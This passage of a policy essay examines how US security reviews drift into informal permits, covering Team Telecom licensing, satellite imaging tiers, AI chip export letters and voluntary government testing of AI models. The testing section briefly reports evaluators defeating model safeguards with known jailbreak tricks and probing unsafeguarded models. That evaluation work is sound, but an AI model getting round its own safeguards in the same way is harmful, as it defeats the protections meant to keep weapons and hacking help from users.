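China Mobile USA, a Delaware company that the Chinese government ultimately controls, applied on September 1, 2011 to carry traffic between the United States and other countries. Exhibits to the government's *Executive Branch Recommendation to the Federal Communications Commission to Deny China Mobile* show that the company and Team Telecom were corresponding by that November. The agencies made no recommendation until July 2, 2018, when they advised the FCC to deny the application, according to TLP's *FCC Denies China Mobile USA Section 214 Application* (2019). The FCC denied it on May 9, 2019, more than seven and a half years after the company applied.

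The FCC (2019) said that the agencies had never before recommended refusing such a license on security or law enforcement grounds. An agency that can hold an application indefinitely rarely needs to recommend a refusal, so this record is weak evidence that the reviews were lenient. Until 2018, China Mobile had no license, no refusal to appeal and no published reason for the delay.

The agencies had a serious case on the merits. The FCC found that Chinese government control created risks that no mitigation agreement could address. The delay is harder to defend, since the company's ownership was clear from the start. The agencies also judged the application "in the current national security environment" (quoted in Fortune, 2018), so an application from 2011 had to meet the standard of 2018.

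Most applicants waited far less. *Statement of Chairman Ajit Pai* (Pai, 2020) gives an average of 260 days for applications that Team Telecom reviewed and cleared from 2016 to 2019. That average leaves out refusals such as China Mobile's and applications that companies abandoned, so it understates the problem. Pai had called the process "broken" in 2016, when the FCC first proposed to reform it.

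### Executive Order 13913 and the published questions

President Trump signed Executive Order 13913 on April 4, 2020, turning Team Telecom into a formal committee under the Attorney General, with the secretaries of defense and homeland security as members. The committee has 120 days for an initial review and can take another 90 for a secondary assessment if standard conditions would not remove the risk. It must then tell the FCC that it has no objection, ask for conditions or recommend a refusal. If the officials cannot agree on a refusal or on unusual conditions, the question goes to the President.

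The FCC adopted matching rules that September. It calculated that most reviews should end within 127 days, including a week to send the recommendation, and the most complex within 238. Its staff would publish standard questions after taking public comment, and applicants would answer them when they applied instead of waiting for a questionnaire. Applicants would also certify that they would obey the wiretapping law, which removed one subject from the negotiations. The committee had to file public notices when it started, extended or finished a review.

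These rules limited how long a review could last but largely let the reviewers decide when it started. The 120 days begin only when the committee's chair decides that the applicant's answers are complete. Four days after Trump signed the order, the law firm HWG (2020) warned that the deadlines "could prove meaningless in practice", because the committee could keep asking questions for months or years before the 120 days began. Michael O'Rielly, the FCC commissioner who had first called for reform, would have preferred a more objective starting point, according to LexBlog.

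The FCC partly closed this gap. If the committee doesn't send its follow-up questions within 30 days of receiving an application, the FCC can start the clock itself. But once the committee has sent them, the FCC sets no limit on how long the chair may take to accept the answers. If the committee misses its final deadline, the FCC may decide without it, but the applicant does not win automatically, whereas an encryption exporter did after 30 days of silence under the 2000 rule. Even after clearing an applicant, the committee can review the license at any time. The FCC also refused to exempt deals that CFIUS had already reviewed.

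### How long applicants waited after the reform

The new filing procedures did not take effect until September 2024, according to the National Law Review's *Team Telecom Streamlining Procedures Take Effect* (2024). The cases below come from the FCC's *Non-Streamlined Submarine Cable Landing License Applications Accepted For Filing* (2025) and, for the CELIA cable, from a later FCC notice (2026).

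| Application | Filed | What had happened | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHI cable (Verizon) | July 25, 2024 | Committee announced its 120-day review on September 26, 2025 | 428 |
| ORCA cable (Edge Cable Holdings) | December 24, 2024 | Committee extended its first review to October 13, 2025 | 293 |
| Sale of Aqua Comms (Americas) | March 25, 2025 | Committee agreed, with conditions, on November 20, 2025 | 240 |
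| Transfer of GI DI Fortress SpinCo | April 11, 2025 | Committee raised no objection on November 17, 2025 | 220 |
| CELIA cable (Telxius) | July 30, 2025 | Committee announced its 120-day review on December 29, 2025 | 152 |

Verizon therefore waited 14 months for a four-month review to begin. According to a further notice from the FCC (2026), the owners of what appears to be the CELIA cable signed a security agreement on July 9, 2026, more than 11 months after Telxius applied. The two finished transfers took 220 and 240 days to reach a recommendation, close to the old average of 260 days for a final FCC decision. A government shutdown in autumn 2025 may explain part of these waits. Five cases are also too few to establish an average, and cables raise harder questions than most applications. But the cases show that Pai compared different periods when he said the reform would halve review time.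 His 127 days started when the committee accepted the applicant's answers, while his 260-day average covered the whole wait for an FCC decision.

The industry reports even longer delays. The Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade group, wrote in *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight* that cable licensing had gone from around nine months to well over three years in some cases. Analysys Mason's *Submarine cables are fundamental to maintaining US tech leadership* (2026), a consultants' report that a cable industry coalition paid for, reports that planning and building a cable takes over five years, up from about three. One large technology company blamed the increase almost entirely on permits.

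Team Telecom cannot be responsible for all of this delay. Cable builders also need approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, coastal states and sometimes environmental agencies. A lawyer told the consultants that the FCC's initial processing had grown from three weeks to as much as six months. But the complaint about unlimited questions before the clock starts matches the FCC's notices.

### Satellite conditions that applicants could not read

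Under a 1967 treaty, governments must authorize and supervise their companies' activities in space. Congress applied this requirement to private imaging satellites, before any existed, in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. The Commerce Department licenses these satellites through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

Before Commerce issued a license, it consulted the defense, intelligence and foreign affairs agencies, which decided among themselves what limits the satellite needed. The agencies feared that commercial pictures would reveal American forces and secret sites. They could rely on classified reasons, because explaining why a particular picture was dangerous could reveal what the government wanted to hide. The public had no chance to comment even on conditions that applied to every satellite. Only the government and existing license holders knew those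 conditions before Commerce put them in a new license. Under the 2006 regulations, an applicant waited up to 120 days, or longer if the agencies wanted more time. A company could design a satellite, apply, and only then learn that it was barred from selling the sharpest pictures it could take.

This worked while American companies had few foreign competitors. By 2020, more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). Commerce barred American radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, from taking images with a resolution finer than 0.5 meters. Some foreign companies were selling radar images at 0.24 meters, which show details about half as wide. Buyers who wanted the finer images bought them abroad, so the restriction lost American firms sales without keeping such images off the market. Loosening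 the limit whenever a foreign company passed it would have let American firms match their rivals but never get ahead of them. NOAA thought the rules had arguably driven some operators to set up overseas.

Commerce first tried to fix the system by making its rules public. In May 2019 it proposed to sort satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups under objective criteria and to publish the standard conditions for public comment. Companies welcomed the openness but objected to nearly everything else. They said that almost every commercial satellite would be classed as high-risk, and that writing the limits into a regulation would make them permanent. Some thought the proposal could set the industry back by decades.

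### Is the same picture already for sale?

The final rule, which Commerce published in May 2020, replaced the question of how dangerous a satellite's pictures might be with the question of who else sells them. Commerce now compares the basic images that a proposed satellite could produce with those already on the market, and puts the satellite in one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** Buyers can get substantially the same images from a source that Commerce does not license, such as a foreign company. The license carries only the minimum conditions, mostly those that a statute requires.
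- **Tier 2:** Only American license holders sell such images. The government can order the operator to limit its imaging temporarily, a power known as "shutter control". The operator also needs the owner's consent before it takes detailed pictures of another object in orbit.
- **Tier 3:** Nobody sells such images. The Tier 2 conditions apply, and the Defense or State Department can ask for further restrictions that last one year, with two possible one-year extensions. Only the secretary of defense or state can ask for more time after that, and cannot delegate the request.

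A satellite moves to a less restricted tier when competitors sell equivalent images, and it does not move back if they go out of business. A new kind of radar satellite might start in Tier 3 and face temporary limits while the military learns to hide from it. If a foreign firm began selling equivalent images a year later, the satellite would move to Tier 1.

Commerce halved the time limit for a license decision to 60 days. If the deadline passes, the applicant can demand an answer within three days, unless both sides agree to an extension. Commerce must presume that an applicant will obey the law, and it cannot refuse a license because of what a satellite can do or the security risk it poses. It can no longer add conditions on its own after it issues a license. Other departments can still dispute a satellite's tier, but only through an official of at least assistant secretary rank, which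 makes vague objections harder to raise.

There is better evidence of what happened to licence conditions after the rule than of what happened to waiting times. The 60-day limit does not show how long applicants actually wait. But in August 2023, three years after the rule took effect, NOAA lifted restrictions that had kept Tier 3 satellites from offering the public their full capabilities, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Under the old system such conditions were permanent, and the agencies had no deadline for justifying them again.

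Under the rule, Commerce asks whether a buyer could substitute one set of images for another. NOAA said expressly that this differs from asking whether the two sets pose the same security risk. Another supplier of similar images could still help a hostile government watch a base more often. Commerce accepted this risk because it could not control the foreign suppliers, and the military would have to adapt to them anyway.

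### A published test for cables

The Commerce Department removed most controls on satellites whose images are comparable to those already sold by others, and kept temporary controls on new technology. The telecom reform kept the review but made it more accountable. Applicants now know the first questions they will be asked, can follow the main stages in public notices, and eventually get a recommendation that the FCC must act on. They still cannot tell when the review will start or what agreement they will have to sign.

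The two reviews differed partly because of what they covered. A satellite image is no longer secret once a foreign company sells it, but a carrier under a hostile government's control remains dangerous however many other carriers there are. The market test that worked for satellites would therefore not work for telecom licences. The FCC could still have limited the time for questions, as Commerce limited the time for decisions.

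In another attempt to shorten the wait, the FCC (2026) adopted a rule in June 2026 that presumes a cable application does not need Team Telecom's review if the applicant has operated cables without incident, certifies that it meets high security standards and accepts continuing oversight. A draft of the order, the FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), listed ten such standards, including no connection to cables under a foreign adversary's control and an audit by an outside firm. A company could check whether it met most of these before it applied. But the draft also required an applicant to have an existing mitigation agreement in good standing, so a newcomer would have to go through a review before it could qualify for the exemption.

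The exemption covers only cables. The FCC cannot decide on T-Mobile's $2 billion plan to buy half of a fiber joint venture until Team Telecom finishes its review, according to Law360's *Team Telecom Probing T-Mobile's Plan To Buy Fiber Co. Stake*. In *Justice Department Begins National Security Review of Verizon-BT Applications*, Keith (2026) reported on December 3 that the Justice Department, which leads the committee, had begun reviewing a plan by Verizon and Britain's BT to combine their international business networks.

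## 2022 to May 2026: export limits on AI chips by private letter

Since 2022, several makers of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, have learned from a private letter that a product they were already selling abroad now needed a license. The letters come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also licenses encryption, and they take effect at once. Telecom carriers, by contrast, can learn from published rules that they need a license.

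These letters impose a legal requirement, so a license that a company seeks because of one is a formal permit. But the process around the letters became less formal. In 2025 BIS restricted a chip that met its published limits, so companies could no longer rely on those limits, and that August the government began to expect a payment that no regulation required.

### A statute with few procedural limits

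The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of dual-use goods, exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, as the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* sets out. BIS can adopt a rule without first proposing it and answering comments, and an exporter generally cannot ask a court to overturn a decision as arbitrary, the usual challenge to a federal agency. An exporter can still bring a constitutional claim, as Philip Karn did in the 1990s. The President must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and explain why, but this duty does not appear to apply to a letter to one company, because the letter does not amend the regulations.

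The Act also makes some promises to applicants. Under its U.S. Code section on licensing, BIS must give its reasons for refusing a license and may not charge a fee for considering an application. Congress said that BIS should generally decide within 30 days, but this is only a goal. The actual timetable is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*:

1. BIS has 9 days to check an application and either decide it or refer it to other departments, such as Defense, Energy and State.
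2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If it does not reply, BIS treats it as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides within 14 days.
4. A department that disagrees with the chair has 5 days to appeal to a more senior committee, which has 11 days to decide. It then has 5 days to appeal to a cabinet-level board, which also has 11.
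5. A department that still disagrees has 5 days to take the case to the President.

These stages add up to 90 days, and BIS must decide the application or send it to the President within that time. But the count can stop while BIS waits for more information, negotiates conditions, checks the foreign buyer or seeks assurances from a foreign government. If the Defense Department does not respond in time, it is treated as consenting. An application is not approved automatically when BIS misses its own deadline, so the exporter is left with neither a license nor a refusal to appeal.

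An is-informed letter puts a product into this process overnight. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* lets the agency tell a company that an export to certain buyers needs a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that the product will end up in, say, a Chinese supercomputer. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give this notice, which may be oral if written confirmation follows within two working days. The law firm Miller & Chevalier has noted that BIS increasingly uses such letters. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a similar directive that the Commerce Department sent to the AI company Anthropic in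 June 2026 about two of its models.

### August 2022: a letter, then a public rule

On August 24, 2022, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, gave investors a sales forecast that included about $400 million from China. Two days later, officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to send its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia, which put those sales in doubt. According to Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* (2022), the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip roughly as powerful as the A100. Nvidia's rival AMD received new restrictions too. The public learned of the restrictions on August 31, when both companies reported them, according to Fortune (2022).

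The order also disrupted Nvidia's own work in China. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that by September 1 the government had let Nvidia transfer the technology it needed there to finish developing the H100, and had allowed exports in support of American A100 customers until March 2023. Officials had corrected an overly broad order in less than a week, but they did so in another private message, which outsiders learned about only because Nvidia disclosed it.

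The Bureau of Industry and Security's public rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on October 13, 48 days after the letter. It applied to the whole industry, added controls on chip-making equipment and invited comments. The letter had served as a stopgap while officials drafted the rule.

### 2025: restrictions that ended in trade talks

Nvidia responded to the public limits by designing less powerful chips for China. It designed one of them, the H20, to comply with the earlier rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license. Officials cited the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer, and on April 14 they said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025). AMD reported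 a similar restriction that week.

Around the same time, news outlets had reported that the administration would spare the H20 after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club (recounted in Data Center Dynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s*). Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, according to its results (2025).

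In mid-July U.S. officials said they would lift the restriction as part of an agreement reached in trade talks with China. Former officials and researchers called this a "strategic misstep", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025). The administration argued that selling China a weaker American chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That is a serious security argument, but officials could have made the same argument in April.

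Letters on chip-design software took a similar course. In May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licenses to sell it to China. The published rules already required a license when a seller knew that a customer would use the software to design the most advanced chips for production in China. The letters extended the requirement to many ordinary customers. Synopsys suspended its financial forecast. BIS withdrew the letters on July 2, after a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its export limits on rare earths, a group of metals that many manufacturers need.

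After the 2022 letter, officials wrote the restriction into a rule for everyone, but they gave up the 2025 restrictions in return for concessions unrelated to the risk they had cited. They may have sent the H20 letter for security reasons and only later found it useful in trade talks. But a company that receives a letter cannot tell whether a public rule or a negotiation will follow, so it has good reason to start lobbying immediately.

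### A share of the revenue

In August 2025 the government granted licenses for the H20, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of this share but "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement", according to Fortune (2025). The companies were paying, or expecting to pay, for a license on terms that no law set out. Of the chip arrangements, this one comes closest to an informal permit. Nvidia's annual report of February 2026 put revenue under those licenses at about $60 million, so the 15% share would at first have been worth only about $9 million.

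On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a larger share, 25%. Huang later described the bargaining in an interview under oath (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The president asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and the president then settled on 25%, which Huang accepted (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). So the rate came from haggling, with no sign that anyone had calculated it from a security risk. The government had obtained its golden share in US Steel in much the same way six months earlier.

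This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its criteria. On January 15, 2026, it stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to export chips up to roughly the H200's level to China and began judging each application individually. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) gives the limits as a total processing performance (a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A company must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and it may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to US customers.

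### Is the payment legal?

The most direct objection to the 15% share is the Export Control Reform Act's ban on fees. Thea Kendler, a former senior official at BIS, said the legal authority for the share was "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The Constitution also forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. The government could respond that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, and a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state.

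The 2026 arrangement does not use the word "fee". The new rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applies when they enter the country, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that this may be a way to collect the 25% without breaking the ban on license fees. Supporters call it a lawful national security tariff, while critics still see it as a license fee, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

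The supporters have the better argument about the tariff's form, since the government announced it publicly, but the critics are more convincing about its substance. Trump made the percentage a condition of H200 sales more than a month before the tariff took effect. And if the chips do endanger the country, a payment to the Treasury doesn't make them less dangerous. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of the earlier 15% arrangement that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue".

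The companies that could most easily challenge the payment have little reason to. Nvidia warned investors in 2025 that a request for a share of its revenue might lead to litigation, but it needs the government's next license. Huang told the House committee that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% for its more advanced Blackwell chips.

### Long waits for licenses

In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of export license applications of all kinds were stuck at BIS, and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Delay is especially expensive for chip makers because a newer model can make unsold stock obsolete within a year or two. Nvidia got its first H20 license in August, four months after the letter. After Trump's December announcement, it got its first H200 license in February 2026, and that covered only small amounts. Nvidia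 said its May forecast assumed no revenue from AI data center chips in China. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July.

BIS later approved far more. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the license records, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Defense Department lists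 as Chinese military companies.

An American license did not guarantee a sale, so licensing accounts for only part of Nvidia's lost sales in China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

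### Speed and secrecy

The strongest argument for letters is that they give buyers no time to stockpile. In April 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged BIS to restrict the H20, citing a news report that Chinese firms had rushed to order $16 billion of Nvidia chips (ARI, 2025). Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the roughly ten weeks before the restriction. If BIS had first spent two months collecting comments on a proposed rule, Chinese companies could have bought billions of dollars' worth more.

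This is a better argument for speed than for secrecy. Because the Act exempts BIS from seeking comments in advance, it can publish a rule that takes effect immediately. Its own regulation lets it notify exporters either privately or in the Federal Register. A letter is still quicker to write, since it has to describe only one company's products, while a rule needs a definition that works for a whole industry. In 2022 BIS took less than seven weeks to go from letters to a rule.

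The longer BIS relies on a letter alone, the more harm the letter's secrecy does. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets a letter too. Nvidia and AMD had to tell their investors about the letters, but a privately held company might tell nobody, and other designers would then have no record of what BIS considered too dangerous to export. A private process also favors companies with political access. Huang could negotiate with the president in person, but few exporters waiting for an answer from BIS can do that.

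## 2023 to May 2026: voluntary government testing of AI models

Through May 2026, an American company could train an AI model on Nvidia's best chips and release it to the public without asking the government, though Nvidia needs a license to sell those chips to China. Developers voluntarily let officials test dozens of models in these years, many before release. The testers showed few signs of turning these tests into informal permits. The first serious pressure on a company's release plans came from the White House in April 2026.

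### What the testers measure

In a national security test, officials or cleared contractors measure how much an AI model would help someone hack computers or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. They ask the model exam questions, give it software tools and a task to complete on an isolated computer, and try to get past the refusals and filters that block harmful requests. Developers often supply a version without these safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer.

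The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model solved 13 of 40 public hacking puzzles, and the best comparison model solved 14. In biology it mostly scored well below human experts but sometimes beat them when given software tools. Publicly known tricks defeated its safeguards in most cases.

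Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. In a joint test that December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the same 40 puzzles at least once in ten tries, but 35% on an average single try. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A hacker who can see whether an attack worked can keep trying, so the ten-try score is often the better guide to the danger.

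A developer could run those 40 puzzles itself, but it cannot run a secret test. Testers have reasons to keep the test items, the threat information behind them, and the detailed results secret. A developer that saw the test items could train its model to pass them, and some weapons questions are dangerous to publish. The threat information can reveal what American intelligence knows about an enemy's program, or how a nuclear weapon works. Detailed results would show an attacker which dangerous tasks a model does well. UK AISI published its hacking results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but withheld its biology findings, and 32 of its 47 hacking tasks were private.

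### A duty to report results

The federal government made its first demand of AI developers in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

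Under the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), companies had to report continuously on their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the results of their own safety tests. The order did not give officials access to the models, promise companies a response or require them to wait for one before releasing a model. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

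### The 2024 agreements

US AISI gained access to the models themselves through agreements it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It would receive major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding.

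In the Claude test, for example, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had access for a "limited period", whose length they did not give, and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release on October 22. They published their full report four weeks later, with a disclaimer warning readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". This disclaimer makes it harder for a customer or a politician to treat a completed test as clearance.

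The institutes' test of o1 could not have served as a reliable clearance. They tested an early version that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version, so they made no claims about other versions.

The best evidence that the agreements were optional is that Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, kept releasing models without one for 20 months before the government announced similar agreements with them. Because the agreements were optional, their coverage was patchy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the 2024 agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

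### Classified tests and what came back

In October 2024 a White House national security memorandum divided the testing among agencies. US AISI would lead voluntary, unclassified tests, and other agencies would run voluntary classified ones. The NSA was to measure how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. It could use classified threat information and "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. Its tests would include automated questions and probing by human experts. Testers could also modify the model to bring out abilities that might not appear in ordinary use.

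The memorandum also called for a plan for classified chemical and biological tests, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. It gave the Energy Department 30 days to finish an initial evaluation once the NNSA had a model at the right classification level. This deadline applied to the testers, and the memorandum did not call on developers to hold back their models in the meantime.

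NNSA experts had already started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). As far as Anthropic knew, no leading AI model had been tested in such an environment before. The pilot ran until February 2025 and expanded to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released without waiting for the NNSA to test it. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

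After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy or medicine. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company's staff. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that almost three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. Harmful prompts are rare in real use, so false alarms matter much more there. The classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second check that looked at several flagged conversations together cleared them.

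So a classified test can give a company useful feedback if officials write a version they can share. The NSA's work is harder to judge because less of it is public, but its specialists and experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of o1's attempts at the hacking puzzles.

### A new name and wider access

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to CIO Dive. The testing continued, and companies gave the testers deeper access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic shared early versions of its safeguards, models with no protection, and internal documents on known weaknesses. One attack the testers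 found led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw.

CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and tested it again after release. It reported two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that British testers met OpenAI staff about once a week from May to August 2025, while the company released two major products, and sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said this work was not tied to any single launch. When testing continues before, during and after a launch, there is no final day on which a company might wait for approval. Both companies had reason to describe the partnership favorably, but they list specific repairs.

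On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies could take part. NIST still described any resulting product changes as voluntary.

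### Britain's tester and China's registry

Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, was built to inform the government and cannot block a release. Its access to models depends on each developer's consent, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the refusal worried British officials. Because developers can refuse, the testing is not an informal permit, but after a refusal the government may learn about a dangerous model only when everyone else does.

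China, by contrast, began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it required public generative AI services, which produce text or images on request, to pass a security assessment and register before launch. According to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its conformity with "core socialist values", which turned registration into a license.

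Loesel, an analyst at a Florida think tank, used China to argue against a White House plan to review models before release. The comparison is limited because Chinese companies were legally required to file from the start, and regulators judged political content as well as danger. But the mechanism he describes requires neither condition. If a company cannot launch until an office accepts its filing, the office can stop the launch by not responding.

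### Mythos Preview and the White House's objection

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. It briefed the government and gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software. Anthropic itself decided to delay release because of a danger it had found, so this was not a case of a government review becoming an informal permit.

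Three weeks later, the company wanted to add about 70 organizations, bringing the total to roughly 120. The White House told Anthropic that it objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites a *Bloomberg* report based on an unnamed official. The official cited security and a shortage of computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint," and said the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

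The government's security concern was reasonable, since each new user adds a way for a powerful hacking tool to leak. But no law required Anthropic to get approval for new customers, and the officials it was talking to had published no criteria and issued no order it could appeal. All four signs of drift were at least partly present, although the evidence comes mainly from anonymous officials and a carefully worded company statement.

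Anthropic also had a lot to lose from a dispute with the government. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Energy Department, whose nuclear experts had tested Claude, began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). At the same time, the administration wanted more access to Mythos, and the NSA was reportedly already using it. The government was therefore Anthropic's customer, its tester and its opponent in a contract dispute, and Anthropic could not easily tell in which role it was objecting.

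### From 90 days to 30

In May the White House drafted an executive order on testing the most capable models. Companies would voluntarily give the government access for up to 90 days before a wider release, according to the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a draft that asked for models "at least" 90 days in advance, which would make 90 days the minimum wait rather than the maximum.

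Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had reportedly objected to the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Some industry officials had asked for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump settled on 30 days and signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this a "minor win" for the industry but said it still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

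The shorter window may even strengthen that fear, because a much smaller threat is enough to make a developer accept a shorter delay. The hypothetical company would accept a 90-day review only to avoid an added risk above 11.25%, but that threshold falls to 3.75% for 30 days and 1.75% for 14 days. A company that can fit the 30 days into its own final testing loses almost nothing by taking part, so high participation would be as weak a sign of pressure here as it was with the cryptographers' papers.

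## June to December 2026: the US government and AI model releases

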